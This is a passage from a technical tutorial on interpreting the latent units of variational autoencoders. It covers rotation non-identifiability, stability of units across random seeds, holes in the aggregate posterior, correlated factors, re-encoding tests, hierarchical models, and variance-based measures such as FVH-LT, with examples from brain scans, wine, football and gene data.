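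Rotation does not change a standard Gaussian prior, so a researcher could not distinguish the two models with any amount of data. But the researcher would report two separate regions after probing the first model, and a shared increase and a trade-off after probing the second.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that such a rotation changes neither the likelihood nor the general form of the lower bound. It gives the example of a face model with separate units for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After one rotation, the first unit becomes 0.75 times head angle plus 0.25 times skin brightness plus 0.61 times hair length. The model reconstructs faces as well as before, but none of its units has a simple meaning any more.

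A non-Gaussian prior rules out plain rotations but not the more general remappings in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. For the logistic prior of the brain-scan model, one such remapping converts each unit to its percentile, converts the percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian, rotates the Gaussian values, and converts back. The new units are again independent and logistic. With a 45-degree rotation of two units, raising one old unit from its centre by one scale moves both new units by about 0.7 scales.

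The theorem concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it does not account for any structure in real data, and that such structure might lead some models to the disentangled solution.

### How much depends on the random seed

Locatello and colleagues therefore also measured what happens in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE variants, six penalty strengths and seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. They knew the true factors of every dataset, so they could score how well each model separated those factors.

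The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. A run with a good seed often scored higher than one with a better setting but a bad seed. The reconstruction error, the lower bound and other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the runs with good seeds.

This also happens with scientific data. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) retrained a model of gene activity from scratch. The cells formed similar clusters each time, but the coordinates of the clusters and the straight-line distances between them changed.

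### Why the axes are often meaningful anyway

If rotation did not affect the objective, meaningful units would appear only by luck. Rolínek and colleagues explain that they appear more often than that because the encoder has no correlations between units, which favours units that move the output in perpendicular directions. Allen's later analysis also shows this effect.

The argument starts from the noise that the encoder adds to each unit. In a decoder with two units and three outputs, suppose unit 1 changes the outputs by (4, −3, 5) and unit 2 changes them by (1, 1, −1). If the noise in the units has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the expected squared error due to noise is 50σ₁² + 3σ₂², because the squared lengths of the two effects are 50 and 3. For active units, the penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through the product σ₁σ₂. Minimizing the error for a given penalty therefore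 requires less noise in unit 1 than in unit 2.

With σ₁σ₂ fixed at 0.01, the lowest possible error is 0.245. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths of the two units' effects are 30.5 and 22.5. Neither unit can then be very noisy without adding substantial error, and the lowest possible error rises to 0.524. The best rotation makes the two effects perpendicular and lowers the error to 0.232. An encoder that could correlate the noise in different units would reach this minimum after any rotation, so no set of axes would give it a lower error than another.

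Rolínek and colleagues tested this by training a β-VAE whose encoder could return correlations. On Higgins and colleagues' images of simple shapes, its disentanglement score was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the usual β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder with no noise. Its units were also almost as far from perpendicular as those of a random decoder.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) repeated the comparison with a still more flexible encoder and ten seeds per model. One standard score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on the same shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of coloured three-dimensional objects. Four other scores fell on both datasets. The more flexible encoder should match the factorised prior better, so the prior alone cannot make the units meaningful.

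A preference for perpendicular effects does not always determine the axes. If two perpendicular effects have the same length, every rotation of them is also perpendicular and gives the same error. Even when the axes are determined, they follow the directions of greatest variation, which may not match any factor a scientist would name.

### Identifiability results from 2025 and 2026

A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its latent units, apart from harmless changes such as their order, sign and scale. Simon and colleagues prove that models with smooth, invertible decoders are identifiable under two main conditions. Different factors must change the output in perpendicular directions at every point, and every combination of factor values must be possible. The proof allows the factors to be correlated.

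They illustrate the second condition with a ball on a rectangular field. Its position could be stored as distances along the two sides, or as a distance and an angle from some point. With either pair, changing one coordinate moves the ball perpendicular to the direction it moves when the other changes. But only the distances along the sides can take every combination of values, because the ball's maximum distance from a point depends on the angle. This condition might explain why Higgins and colleagues' model separated horizontal from vertical position, even though diagonal axes would also have been perpendicular.

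In experiments on artificial data that met these conditions, invertible networks with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects often recovered the true factors almost perfectly. The same networks without the penalty fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the factors. Brain scans and photographs may not meet the conditions. For example, two factors that alter the same voxels in similar ways would violate the first condition.

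Other recent results give weaker guarantees. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies models with binary outputs in which each output's probability depends on a weighted sum of the latent units. Even if training also learns the prior, the data determine the decoder up to a rotation, with an error that shrinks rapidly as the number of outputs grows. This tightly constrains the latent space as a whole, but it doesn't fix the meaning of individual units, because a rotation can mix them.

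Independent component analysis is one way to choose the rotation afterwards. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) applies it to the latent space of a plain autoencoder and, on synthetic images, gets better average results than a β-VAE and two other specialised models. The method needs non-Gaussian factors, so it may work poorly in a VAE whose prior pushes the codes towards a Gaussian.

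The axes can also be fixed by design. *PCA-VAE* replaces the random latent draw with principal component analysis of the encoder's features, which gives perpendicular axes ordered by variance. This determines the axes for a given encoder, but a retrained encoder may produce different features.

### Before naming a unit

None of these theorems guarantees that a particular unit of a particular trained VAE would return in another run. Anyone who wants to call unit 12 "the hippocampus unit" has to check:

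1. Train the model several times with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and discard the inactive units.
2. Encode the same held-out examples with every model, and correlate the encoded means of each unit in one run with those of each unit in another.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible. The sign does not matter, because a unit can reverse between runs.
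4. Probe the matched units, reverse the direction of the shift where the correlation is negative, and compare the maps.

The last step is necessary because the matching uses only the encoder, while the claim is about the decoder. The correlation also has to be higher than 0.71. Each new unit has that correlation with an old one after a 45-degree rotation, but the old unit accounts for only half of the new unit's variance.

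Agreement between runs can also help to choose a model. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) introduced UDR, which scores a model by how consistent its units are across seeds. In tests on 5,400 models and three datasets, UDR often ranked models more accurately than scores that use the true factors. This qualifies the conclusion of Locatello and colleagues, since comparing runs provides information that no single run's loss does. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies UDR to models of a language model's internal activity, comparing all ten pairs of five runs.

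If a unit has no good match in the new run, a linear regression of its encoded mean on all the new run's units can show what happened to it. If they predict it almost perfectly, the new run still encodes the information, but along a different direction, and the finding applies to a group of units instead of one. *Mechanistic Independence* proves identifiability for groups of units, where the units within each group may be mixed together.

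A researcher could also define the direction from the data, by shifting the latent vector from the average control towards the average patient instead of along an axis. If retraining only rotates the latent space, this direction rotates with it and the decoded change stays the same. More general remappings can bend the straight line between the two averages. Syrota and colleagues show that even these remappings preserve the shortest path between two examples, provided that length is measured by how much the decoded output changes along the path and that the decoder never gives two latent vectors the same output.

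A unit that appears in every training run may still have the wrong name. If grey matter tends to shrink in the hippocampus and a neighbouring region together, the direction of greatest variation includes both, and every run may produce the same unit that changes both. Retraining would confirm that this unit is stable, but only a full map of its effects would show that "the hippocampus unit" also changes the neighbouring region.

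## Units that depend on one another

Suppose one unit in a model controls the size of the hippocampus and another controls the size of a neighbouring region. If the two regions tend to shrink together, the values of the two units will be correlated across patients. Shifting one unit while holding the other fixed then creates a combination of values that the encoder rarely or never produced during training. The factorised prior allows this combination, but the decoder learned only from latent vectors that came from the encoder.

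### Where the encoded data lie

Encoding every example in a dataset of N examples and averaging the results gives the aggregate posterior:

q(h) = (1/N) Σₙ q(h|xₙ)

*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) calls the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior the "hole problem". A hole is a region with high density under the prior but low density under the aggregate posterior. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) notes that the decoder almost never receives points from such regions during training, so nothing constrains its output there.

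Training pushes the aggregate posterior toward the prior, but only weakly. The average penalty in the lower bound is the sum of the information that the latent vector carries about the data and the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior. This divergence can be small even when the mismatch is large. If two units each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset but a correlation of 0.9, the divergence is only 0.83, while a single precisely placed unit can have a penalty of 3.8.

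The correlation matters much more for a probe. When the second unit is at 0, the first has a standard deviation of only 0.44 in the encoded data. Raising the first unit by 1 moves it 2.3 of these standard deviations from its usual value, and a traversal that ends at 3 moves it 6.9.

*D2C* (2021) constructs a more extreme case. It divides a truncated Gaussian prior into regions of equal probability and puts the encoded data in only half of them. Almost half of all draws from the prior then land in holes. If the data follow the shape of the prior within the occupied regions, the divergence is only about 0.7.

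The base point itself can be in a hole. If a unit's codes cluster tightly around −1 for one class of images and around 1 for another, their mean is 0, but no image is encoded near 0. Correlations between units would not reveal this, so plotting each unit's codes is also worthwhile.

*Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that holes damage the output. They trained an ordinary VAE, then fitted a more flexible prior to its encoded data. On photographs of faces, this lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 48.7 to 39.0. The second stage fits only the prior, so the gain comes from giving the decoder better latent vectors. However, the new prior need not factorise, so a unit may have no single centre and scale that apply for all values of the other units.

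### When the true factors are correlated

When factors are correlated, a model that gives each one its own independent unit fits the data worse than a model whose units mix them. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use the example of foot length and body height. With an independent unit for each, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often. They prove that if the true factors are dependent and the prior factorises, a model can match the data distribution exactly only if its units mix the factors. The proof assumes that a smooth, invertible map can turn the factors into independent latent units. For correlated data, this goes further than the earlier result of Locatello and colleagues, who showed that a disentangled model may fit no better than an entangled one.

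Suppose both measurements are standardised Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9. Two independent standard Gaussian units can reproduce them exactly:

foot length = 0.975h₁ + 0.224h₂

height = 0.975h₁ − 0.224h₂

Raising unit 1 makes a person larger overall. Raising unit 2 makes the feet slightly longer and the person slightly shorter. Both probes produce plausible people, but neither changes foot length alone. Raising foot length by 1 without changing height requires raising unit 1 by 0.51 and unit 2 by 2.24. The resulting vector is 2.3 standard deviations from the centre, exactly as unusual as the shifted vector in the model with one unit per factor, because people of average height with long feet are rare whichever units the model uses.

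Träuble and colleagues tested this on 4,260 models. They correlated pairs of factors in artificial images, using a parameter σ to set how far the factors could deviate from a straight-line relationship. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They trained 2,880 of the models without labels, using six VAE variants, each with six settings and five random seeds.

With σ at 0.2 or 0.4, models trained on images of coloured 3D objects typically used two units for the correlated pair, object size and viewing angle. One unit changed both factors along the main line of correlation, and the other changed them perpendicular to it, as in the foot-length example. The second unit's full traversal often seemed to stay within the range of the training data.

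They also computed a score for how hard it is to separate two factors in the latent units, where higher means more entangled:

| Images | Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional objects | Size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Simple flat shapes | Rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
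| Robot arm | Two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Other pairs of factors in the same models had median scores of about 0.09, 0.13 and 0.16, so the effect is large for the three-dimensional objects but small for the other two datasets. The effect did not show up in standard disentanglement scores, which combine all the factors.

Traversals can still work outside the training data. Träuble and colleagues trained a model on images in which size and angle were strongly correlated, then gave it images of combinations with practically zero probability in training, such as a large object at a small angle. The model reconstructed these images correctly, and traversals that started from them changed the other factors as expected. The codes of the new combinations extended the grid formed by the codes of the training images. This was a favourable case because the images were simple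 and the model had separated all the other factors well, so a decoder that generates brain scans might not extrapolate as well.

A few labels can undo much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression that predicts the two factors from the two entangled units, then replaced the units with the predictions. At the strongest correlation, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. To probe one factor, one could invert the regression to find the combined shift in both units that changes that factor and leaves the other alone. Linear regression failed when the correlation spread over more than two units or when a factor, such as colour, had no natural order.

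Training on pairs of images that differ in only one factor worked better still, and often separated the factors perfectly even when they were strongly correlated. This method requires no factor labels, but someone has to find such pairs.

### Decoding and encoding again

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, developed a way to test whether units can move separately. They change one unit, decode the result, encode the output again, and look at which units have changed:

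1. Draw a latent vector h from the prior.
2. Make a copy, h′, in which a fresh random value replaces unit j.
3. Decode both vectors.
4. Encode both outputs, and keep the encoder's means, r(h) and r(h′).
5. Compare r(h) with r(h′) in every unit k, and repeat for many draws of h.

The result is the latent response matrix M, with one row for each unit changed and one column for each unit that might respond:

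Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(rₖ(h′) − rₖ(h))²]

This works because the decoder learns to ignore the encoder's noise around each image's code. Encoding the output again therefore removes much of the meaningless variation and keeps the changes that affected the image.

The factor of one half makes Mⱼⱼ equal 1 when the encoder recovers both values of unit j exactly, because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2. If the unit has collapsed, both outputs are the same and Mⱼⱼ = 0. For a linear decoder with one unit, Mⱼⱼ is 1 − σ², where σ is the encoder's standard deviation. Mⱼⱼ is therefore 0.99 for a precise unit with σ = 0.1 and 0.19 for a nearly collapsed one with σ = 0.9.

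Half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance. Mⱼₖ² is therefore the average variance of the re-encoded unit k when only unit j varies, which is the numerator of the total Sobol' index. Like that index, it includes interactions and averages over many base points.

An off-diagonal entry Mⱼₖ measures how much changing unit j alters the re-encoded value of unit k. When two units encode a periodic factor such as rotation, Mⱼₖ and Mₖⱼ are both large. Suppose the two units store an angle as a point on a circle of radius √2, and the decoder uses only the direction of the point from the centre. The vector (1, 1) decodes to an object at 45 degrees. Setting the first unit to 0 gives (0, 1), which decodes to an object at 90 degrees. The encoder maps that object to (0, 1.41), so the second unit has changed from 1 to 1.41 although only the first was perturbed.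 Averaged over the prior, both diagonal entries are 1 and both off-diagonal entries are about 0.29. Leeb and colleagues recommend treating such a pair as a single variable.

The main experiments used a β-VAE with 24 latent units and β = 4, trained on artificial images of coloured objects in a room. The diagonal entries fell into two clear groups, one close to 0 and the other close to 1. Units 16 and 22 together controlled the colour of the floor, and the codes formed a separate cluster for each of the ten floor colours.

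In another pair of units, changing unit 20 altered the re-encoded value of unit 4, but changing unit 4 hardly altered that of unit 20. Unit 20 mainly controlled the object's size. A standard score based only on the encoder had also linked unit 4 with size. Leeb and colleagues attribute this link to a correlation caused by unit 20.

The paper calls unit 20 a "parent" of unit 4 in a learned causal graph. This goes further than the evidence, because the model draws all 24 units independently and has no arrows between them. Changing unit 20 affects unit 4 only after the units are decoded into an image and that image is encoded again. The effect could come from the decoder, if changing unit 20 alters something in the image that unit 4 normally controls, or from the encoder, if it encodes the new image incorrectly. Comparing the decoded images directly would help distinguish these explanations.

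Leeb and colleagues also built a disentanglement score from a version of the matrix in which the replacement values come from images that differ in one known factor. The score is higher when each unit responds to only one factor. With 24 units, it rose from 0.52 at β = 1 to 0.78 at β = 8. On simulated images of a robot arm, a model with β = 8 scored a perfect 1, but its encoder-based score was only 0.13. The new score does not require the units to cover all the factors, so a model with a single working unit could score 1.

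The same round trip helps locate holes. In a two-unit model of handwritten digits, Leeb and colleagues compared each latent vector with its re-encoded value. Re-encoding moved the vectors apart along the boundaries between clearly different digits, which suggests holes there. In the model of coloured objects, a straight line between two encoded images passed through blurred, unrealistic shapes, while a curved path close to the encoded data avoided them. But distance from the data does not reliably predict unrealistic images, because the digit model still produced recognisable digits near the edges of a latent range from −4 to 4.

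A researcher can apply this check to an ordinary probe by encoding the two outputs the probe already produces. A 64-unit model requires 65 encoder passes. If raising unit 12 by one scale also changes the re-encoded value of unit 30, the map for unit 12 may not describe a separate feature. Small changes in the re-encoded values of other units do not prove that the shifted vector is realistic, because the encoder was not trained on the decoder's mistakes.

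Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that their tools rely on meaningful directions lining up with individual units. Their maps of the latent space need a dense grid of points, which takes too much computation for large models. Their experiments used mostly artificial datasets, but the response matrix needs no labels, so it could still be useful for real data.

### Observing a unit and setting it

So far, the model itself has drawn the units independently, and any dependence has come from the data. In a model with several latent layers, such as those of Rezende and colleagues, the dependence is part of the model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual top-down form:

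p(x, h) = p(x|h⁽¹⁾) p(h⁽¹⁾|h⁽²⁾) … p(h⁽ᴸ⁾)

Here h⁽ᴸ⁾ is the top layer and h⁽¹⁾ is the one closest to the output.

For a lower unit, observing a value and setting it are different operations. Suppose a top unit t has two children, a and b:

a = 0.8t + 0.6ε₁

b = 0.8t + 0.6ε₂

where t, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard Gaussians. If we generate many samples and keep those in which a is near 2, the average value of t in them is 1.6, because a high a usually comes from a high t. The average of b is 1.28, because b has the same parent. If we instead set a to 2 by replacing its equation, t and b still average 0.

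If a pixel's value is a + b, its average is 3.28 when we observe a = 2 but 2 when we set a to 2. A one-unit probe sets the unit, so it estimates what a does to the image, while the observed average describes the images in which a happens to be high.

Setting a lower unit can create a combination of values that the model would almost never produce. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) calls an intervention "faithful" if its outputs are ones that the original model could have generated. It shows that setting a group of internal variables is faithful if the values stay within the group's normal range and the group shares no latent ancestors with the other variables. Units a and b share the ancestor t, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

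Their own experiments change whole groups of internal variables. They generate two images, copy one group's values from the second into the calculation of the first, and average the absolute change over many pairs. Because the copied values occurred together in a real run of the generator, they are consistent with one another, though they may clash with the first image's other internal values.

### Choosing centres in a layered model

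A lower unit has no fixed centre, because its prior depends on the layer above. The solution is to work with the noise instead. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, write each layer as:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = μ(h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾) + σ(h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾) ε⁽ˡ⁾

The noise values ε are independent standard Gaussians in every layer, so their prior is factorised even though the prior over the units is not. A probe can start with all the noise at 0, which puts each top-layer unit at its prior mean and each lower unit at the mean set by its parents. Raising one noise value to 1 shifts that unit by one standard deviation of its conditional prior, and the probe then has to recompute every layer below.

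In the example, a has a centre of 0 and a scale of 0.6 when t is 0. Its standard deviation over all samples is 1, so a shift of one standard deviation would be 1.67 conditional scales. If t rises to 1, the centre of a moves to 0.8, so leaving a at 0 would put it 1.33 conditional scales below its new centre.

Recomputing the lower layers matters even more when the output depends only on the bottom layer. If a researcher raises a top unit but holds every lower unit at its old value, the output cannot change, so the map is blank however important the top unit is. Recomputing the lower layers with the same noise lets the effect reach the output. A researcher can also resample the lower layers, as *Low-Quality Image Detection by Hierarchical VAE* (2024) does when it keeps the higher layers of an encoded image and samples the rest. Averaging over such samples gives the marginal mean for the top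 unit, whereas fixed noise gives the result at only one base point.

### Experiments on different layers

Zhao and colleagues trained a three-layer VAE on handwritten digits and another on photographs of house numbers. They redrew all the noise in one layer at a time, kept the noise in the other two fixed, and looked at how the images varied. Almost all the variation came from the top layer. Redrawing the noise in the middle or bottom layer made only very minor local changes.

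But the bottom layer contained nearly everything needed to generate the digits. When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly encoded an image into the bottom layer and decoded it again, without using the upper layers, the samples looked about as good as those from the full model. They prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind can always be sampled using its bottom layer alone.

The two results are consistent if the top layer almost completely determines the bottom one. Suppose a bottom unit equals t + 0.05ε, where t is the value of its parent in the top layer and ε is noise. Raising ε by 1 moves the unit by only 0.05 and barely changes the image. Shifting the unit by its overall standard deviation of about 1 might change the image a lot, but that shift is 20 times the unit's standard deviation given its parent, so the resulting combination of parent and child values practically never occurs.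 A blank map for a lower unit can therefore mean that the unit adds little of its own, even though it passes on a great deal from the top layer.

Zhao and colleagues responded with a "flat" design, in which all the units have one factorised prior but some pass through more decoder layers than others. Every unit again has a fixed centre and scale. In their digit model, which had two units at each of three levels, the lowest level controlled stroke width, the middle level controlled the digit's width and slant, and the top level mostly controlled which digit it was. But the factors still depended on one another. Zeros are usually wide and ones narrow, so setting the middle level to "wide" produced more zeros than ones, and averaging over the other levels would mix the effect of width with a change of digit.

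Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2025), in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models*, measured how far each level must move to change the image by the same amount. They trained a small network to perturb one level at a time, stopping each time when a second network had the same difficulty matching the changed images to the originals. In BigBiGAN, a generative adversarial network with six levels, the average distance rose from 0.67 at the first level to 21.2 at the fifth. At the sixth, even a distance of 595 had little effect, so the model hardly used that level.

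They repeated the test on a small layered VAE with 24 latent variables in three groups. The distances were 0.04, 0.96 and 1.18, so the top group was by far the most sensitive. Each distance is measured across a whole group, so it also depends on how many units the group has and how widely they normally vary. Dividing each shift by the units' conditional scales would make the comparison fairer.

Prashant, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models*, perturbed individual units in a layered model that also learned which units were parents of which. The model had 62 latent units in three layers and was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. To see what a unit did, they moved its ancestors five standard deviations from their means, kept the remaining units at their means, and compared the images before and after resetting the unit to its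 mean. This shows what the unit contributes when its ancestors are far from their means, which perturbing it with all other units at their means would not show.

One top unit corresponded to the digit 9. One of its two children controlled the straight stroke in the lower half, and the other controlled the loop and the overall thickness. The pictures suggest a persuasive hierarchy, but they come from shifting units by five standard deviations, far outside the usual range, so they may exaggerate or distort what the units do in ordinary digits. The learned graph also did not fully satisfy the conditions under which Prashant and colleagues prove that the data determine its structure, so another training run might divide the 9 differently.

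## Measuring the effect of a perturbation instead of looking at it

Even when a map is accurate, someone still has to look at it and decide what has changed. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, objected to comparing algorithms by eye. They accepted that traversals can reveal when a model has failed to separate the factors in its data, but argued that a reliable comparison would require traversals from many reference images, random seeds and points during training, and that having a person judge them all would be too slow and subjective. They also conceded that looking at traversals was the only practical option when the true factors were unknown.

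Their own measure requires known factors. To test for size, for example, they take images in which size is fixed and everything else varies. They encode the images and divide each unit's values by that unit's standard deviation over the whole dataset. The unit that varies least is the best candidate for size. After many such trials, a majority vote assigns each unit to a factor, and the score is the share of trials in which the assignment is correct.

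This fixed a flaw in an earlier score by Higgins and colleagues. That score gave 100% to a model with units for horizontal position, vertical position and size but none for rotation, because the score's classifier could identify rotation by elimination.

Unlike a perturbation, which measures what the units control, the new score measures what they encode. It uses only the encoder, so replacing the decoder with one that ignored every unit would not change the score.

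### Encoding and controlling

A unit encodes a property if its encoded value helps predict that property in real data. It controls the property if shifting it changes the property in the decoder's output.

A unit can encode a property without controlling it. Suppose one unit of a face model sets the amount of wrinkling, another sets how grey the hair is, and their encoded values have a correlation of 0.9. If wrinkling is proportional to the first unit, the hair unit alone predicts 81% of the variance in wrinkling, even though shifting it changes only the hair.

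A simple test can also miss a property that a unit controls. If a pixel's brightness is h², where h is the unit's value, raising h from 0 to 2 raises the brightness by 4. But if h has a standard Gaussian distribution, a linear regression of brightness on h explains none of the variance, because h and −h are equally likely and give the same brightness.

### The variance that a unit produces

Lang and colleagues developed a measure of control that requires no known factors and works on tables of numbers as well as images. They call it feature variance heterogeneity via latent traversal, or FVH-LT. It has six steps:

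1. Train the same model several times, usually ten.
2. Encode each data point, and choose one unit to vary. Hold the other units at values drawn from the encoder's distribution for that data point.
3. Move the chosen unit through a series of evenly spaced values, and decode each one.
4. Calculate the variance of every output feature across the series.
5. Average these variances over the data points, which gives one number for each pair of unit and feature.
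6. Align the units across the trained models, and average again.

The result is a matrix with one row per unit and one column per feature, which the researchers display as a heat map. Because variances cannot cancel, the method would detect unit 2's effect on the example pixel h₁(1 + h₂)², which a probe from the centre misses.

If the steps are small enough that the decoder responds almost linearly, each variance is approximately the squared derivative of the feature with respect to the unit, multiplied by the variance of the unit's values in the series. The variance of those values is about a²/3 for a fine series that extends a distance a on either side of its centre. The matrix therefore estimates the average squared entries of the Jacobian, which also put an upper limit on the total Sobol' index.

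Lang and colleagues found that a series of values centred on each data point's encoded value identified informative units better than a series over a fixed range. A fixed range can miss the values that a unit takes. For example, in one of their models of handwritten digits, the informative units had an average penalty of about 8 in the lower bound. A unit with that penalty and an encoder variance of 0.01 would have an encoded mean about 3.5 from zero, outside the fixed range of −2 to 2 that they nevertheless used for the digits.

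Their other ranges were 1 in either direction for photographs of faces, 5 for most real tabular data, and 15 encoder standard deviations for synthetic data. When a unit moves by up to 5 in either direction, at least 40% of the steps lie more than three prior standard deviations from 0, so much of the measured variance may come from values that the decoder rarely saw in training. The link to the Jacobian is also loose over such distances.

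A range of 15 encoder standard deviations gives stronger units smaller steps, so their variances can come out almost the same as those of weaker units. Giving every unit a range of the same width avoids this.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For faces, Lang and colleagues used 1,000 images and 1,000 steps per unit, or 20 million decoder passes for 20 units. This took about an hour per trained model, while training took four minutes. Twenty steps would be enough for most smooth responses, and the time saved could be used for more images.

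### Aligning units across trained models

Unit 3 in one trained model may correspond to unit 7 in another, so averaging the matrices row by row would mix unrelated effects. Lang and colleagues first use a "greedy alignment strategy":

1. In each model, divide the units into two clusters by their average divergence from the prior, and call the higher cluster informative.
2. Choose the model with the most informative units as the reference.
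3. Correlate the matrix row of each informative unit in the reference with that of each informative unit in another model.
4. Pair the two units with the highest correlation, remove them, and repeat until no correlation exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.5 in most experiments and 0.3 for digits.
5. Pair the remaining units at random.

This matches units by what they control, whereas correlating their encoded means matches them by what they encode. Agreement between the matched rows is weak evidence that the units are stable, because the procedure pairs units whose rows are similar.

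Taking the best pair first can make the overall match worse. Suppose unit A in the reference has a correlation of 0.9 with unit C in another model and 0.8 with unit D, while unit B has a correlation of 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. The procedure pairs A with C, which leaves B with D at 0.1, below the threshold. Pairing A with D and B with C would have given two correlations of 0.8. Lang and colleagues mention the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall pairing, but point out that it would still need the other steps, such as excluding uninformative units.

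With a threshold of 0.5, the procedure can also accept units that mix two effects. Suppose six units each control a separate group of features, all of equal size and with equal variance. Rotating the first two units by 45 degrees gives two new units that each produce half the original variance in each of the first two groups. Each new row has a correlation of 0.63 with each of the two rows it replaces, so the procedure would accept the match.

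The two new rows are also identical, although one unit raises both groups of features together and the second raises one group while lowering the other. Variance has no sign, so it can't distinguish the two. In the earlier brain example, a unit that adds grey matter to both the hippocampus and the cerebellum would look the same as one that adds it to one region and removes it from the other.

Lang and colleagues also reduce the matrix to a single number, the latent space separation index. Its main part compares every pair of rows by summing the absolute differences between them and dividing by the total size of the rows. The result is 1 for rows that share no features and 0 for identical rows. Two further factors lower the index if the units cover only some of the features or if a few units dominate.

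One badly mixed pair hardly affects this index. In the example with six units, the rotation lowers the index only from 1 to 0.93, because 14 of the 15 pairs still share no features.

They tested their methods on two synthetic datasets with known factors, one with 15 features and four factors and the other with 100 features and six factors. The heat maps for their own VAE variant, bfVAE, closely matched the true links between factors and features, and were blank for units beyond the true number of factors. The separation index was 0.89 on the smaller dataset and 0.91 on the larger one.

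Lang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the separation index agrees consistently with the scores of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih. On the larger dataset, the β-VAE ranks last of six models on all three measures. On the smaller one, it has the lowest separation index (0.37) but the third-highest score on Kim and Mnih's measure (0.89).

### Wine, football and genes

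A numerical measure is useful when the data are tabular. A traversal of a wine model is a list of changing acidities and densities, which readers cannot take in at a glance as they can the row of faces from a face model.

Lang and colleagues trained a model with six latent units on 3,918 white wines. One unit mainly changed fixed acidity, citric acid and pH. A second changed chlorides, and a third changed volatile acidity. A fourth changed density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide. This grouping makes chemical sense, since alcohol lowers a wine's density and sugar raises it. The other two units were uninformative.

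They also trained a version in which the wine's quality rating was a separate input, and varied it. The resulting variance was 0.54 for alcohol, 0.25 for density, 0.17 for volatile acidity, 0.14 for chlorides, and at most 0.09 for every other chemical feature. They suggest that a winemaker could set the rating high and generate candidate recipes. But the rating controls only the decoder's output, and the decoder learned which features tend to accompany good ratings, so adding alcohol to a poor wine might not improve it.

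The names of units can still be subjective. In a model of football statistics, Lang and colleagues use the name "game control" for a unit that changes fouls, red cards, free kicks and possession, but another reader might call it rough play. Likewise, a variance map of a face shows which pixels a unit changes, but someone still has to look at the traversal to decide whether the change is in hairstyle or lighting. Some of the football model's groupings may also be accidental, because it had only 102 training examples, each with 16 statistics.

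The units were much less well separated on gene data, with a separation index of only 0.08 for 20,264 genes and 640 training samples. The researchers attribute this to biology, because genes act in overlapping groups and one gene can take part in several processes. If they are right, units that control separate sets of genes would describe the cell poorly, and a low index would not mean that the model had failed.

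To measure what the units encode, the same paper predicts each unit's encoded mean from the input features with a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The regression divides each association into a part specific to one unit and a part that several units share.

The two methods generally led to the same conclusions, but their separation indices can differ widely. On football data, the bfVAE's index was 0.13 from the decoder and 0.46 from the regression. On the larger synthetic dataset, the values were 0.91 and 0.64, respectively. The regression may have scored higher on football because such regressions often keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. The decoder has to change all of them to produce a realistic match, so its rows overlap more.

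### What slopes, correlations and variances miss

*Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* maps slopes instead of variances. The researchers trained a model with 20 latent units on 4,800 simulated months of sea surface temperature, ocean heat and outgoing longwave radiation, which indicates cloud cover. For each map, they move one unit through 6,000 evenly spaced values from −3 to 3 with the others at 0, then fit a straight line to the decoded values at every location.

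A slope gives the sign of a response, which a variance does not, but it misses symmetric responses. The table compares four measures for simple pixels. The probe raises the unit from 0 to 1, and the other measures use a traversal from −3 to 3 in small steps.

| Pixel value | Probe | Slope | Correlation with the unit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01h | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| −h | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
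| h² | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| max(0, h − 1) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The correlation does not measure the size of an effect. The first pixel hardly changes but has a perfect correlation, because its response is exactly linear. Reporting both the slope and the variance would cover all four cases. If the pixel's variance is much larger than the squared slope times the variance of the unit's values, the response is far from linear.

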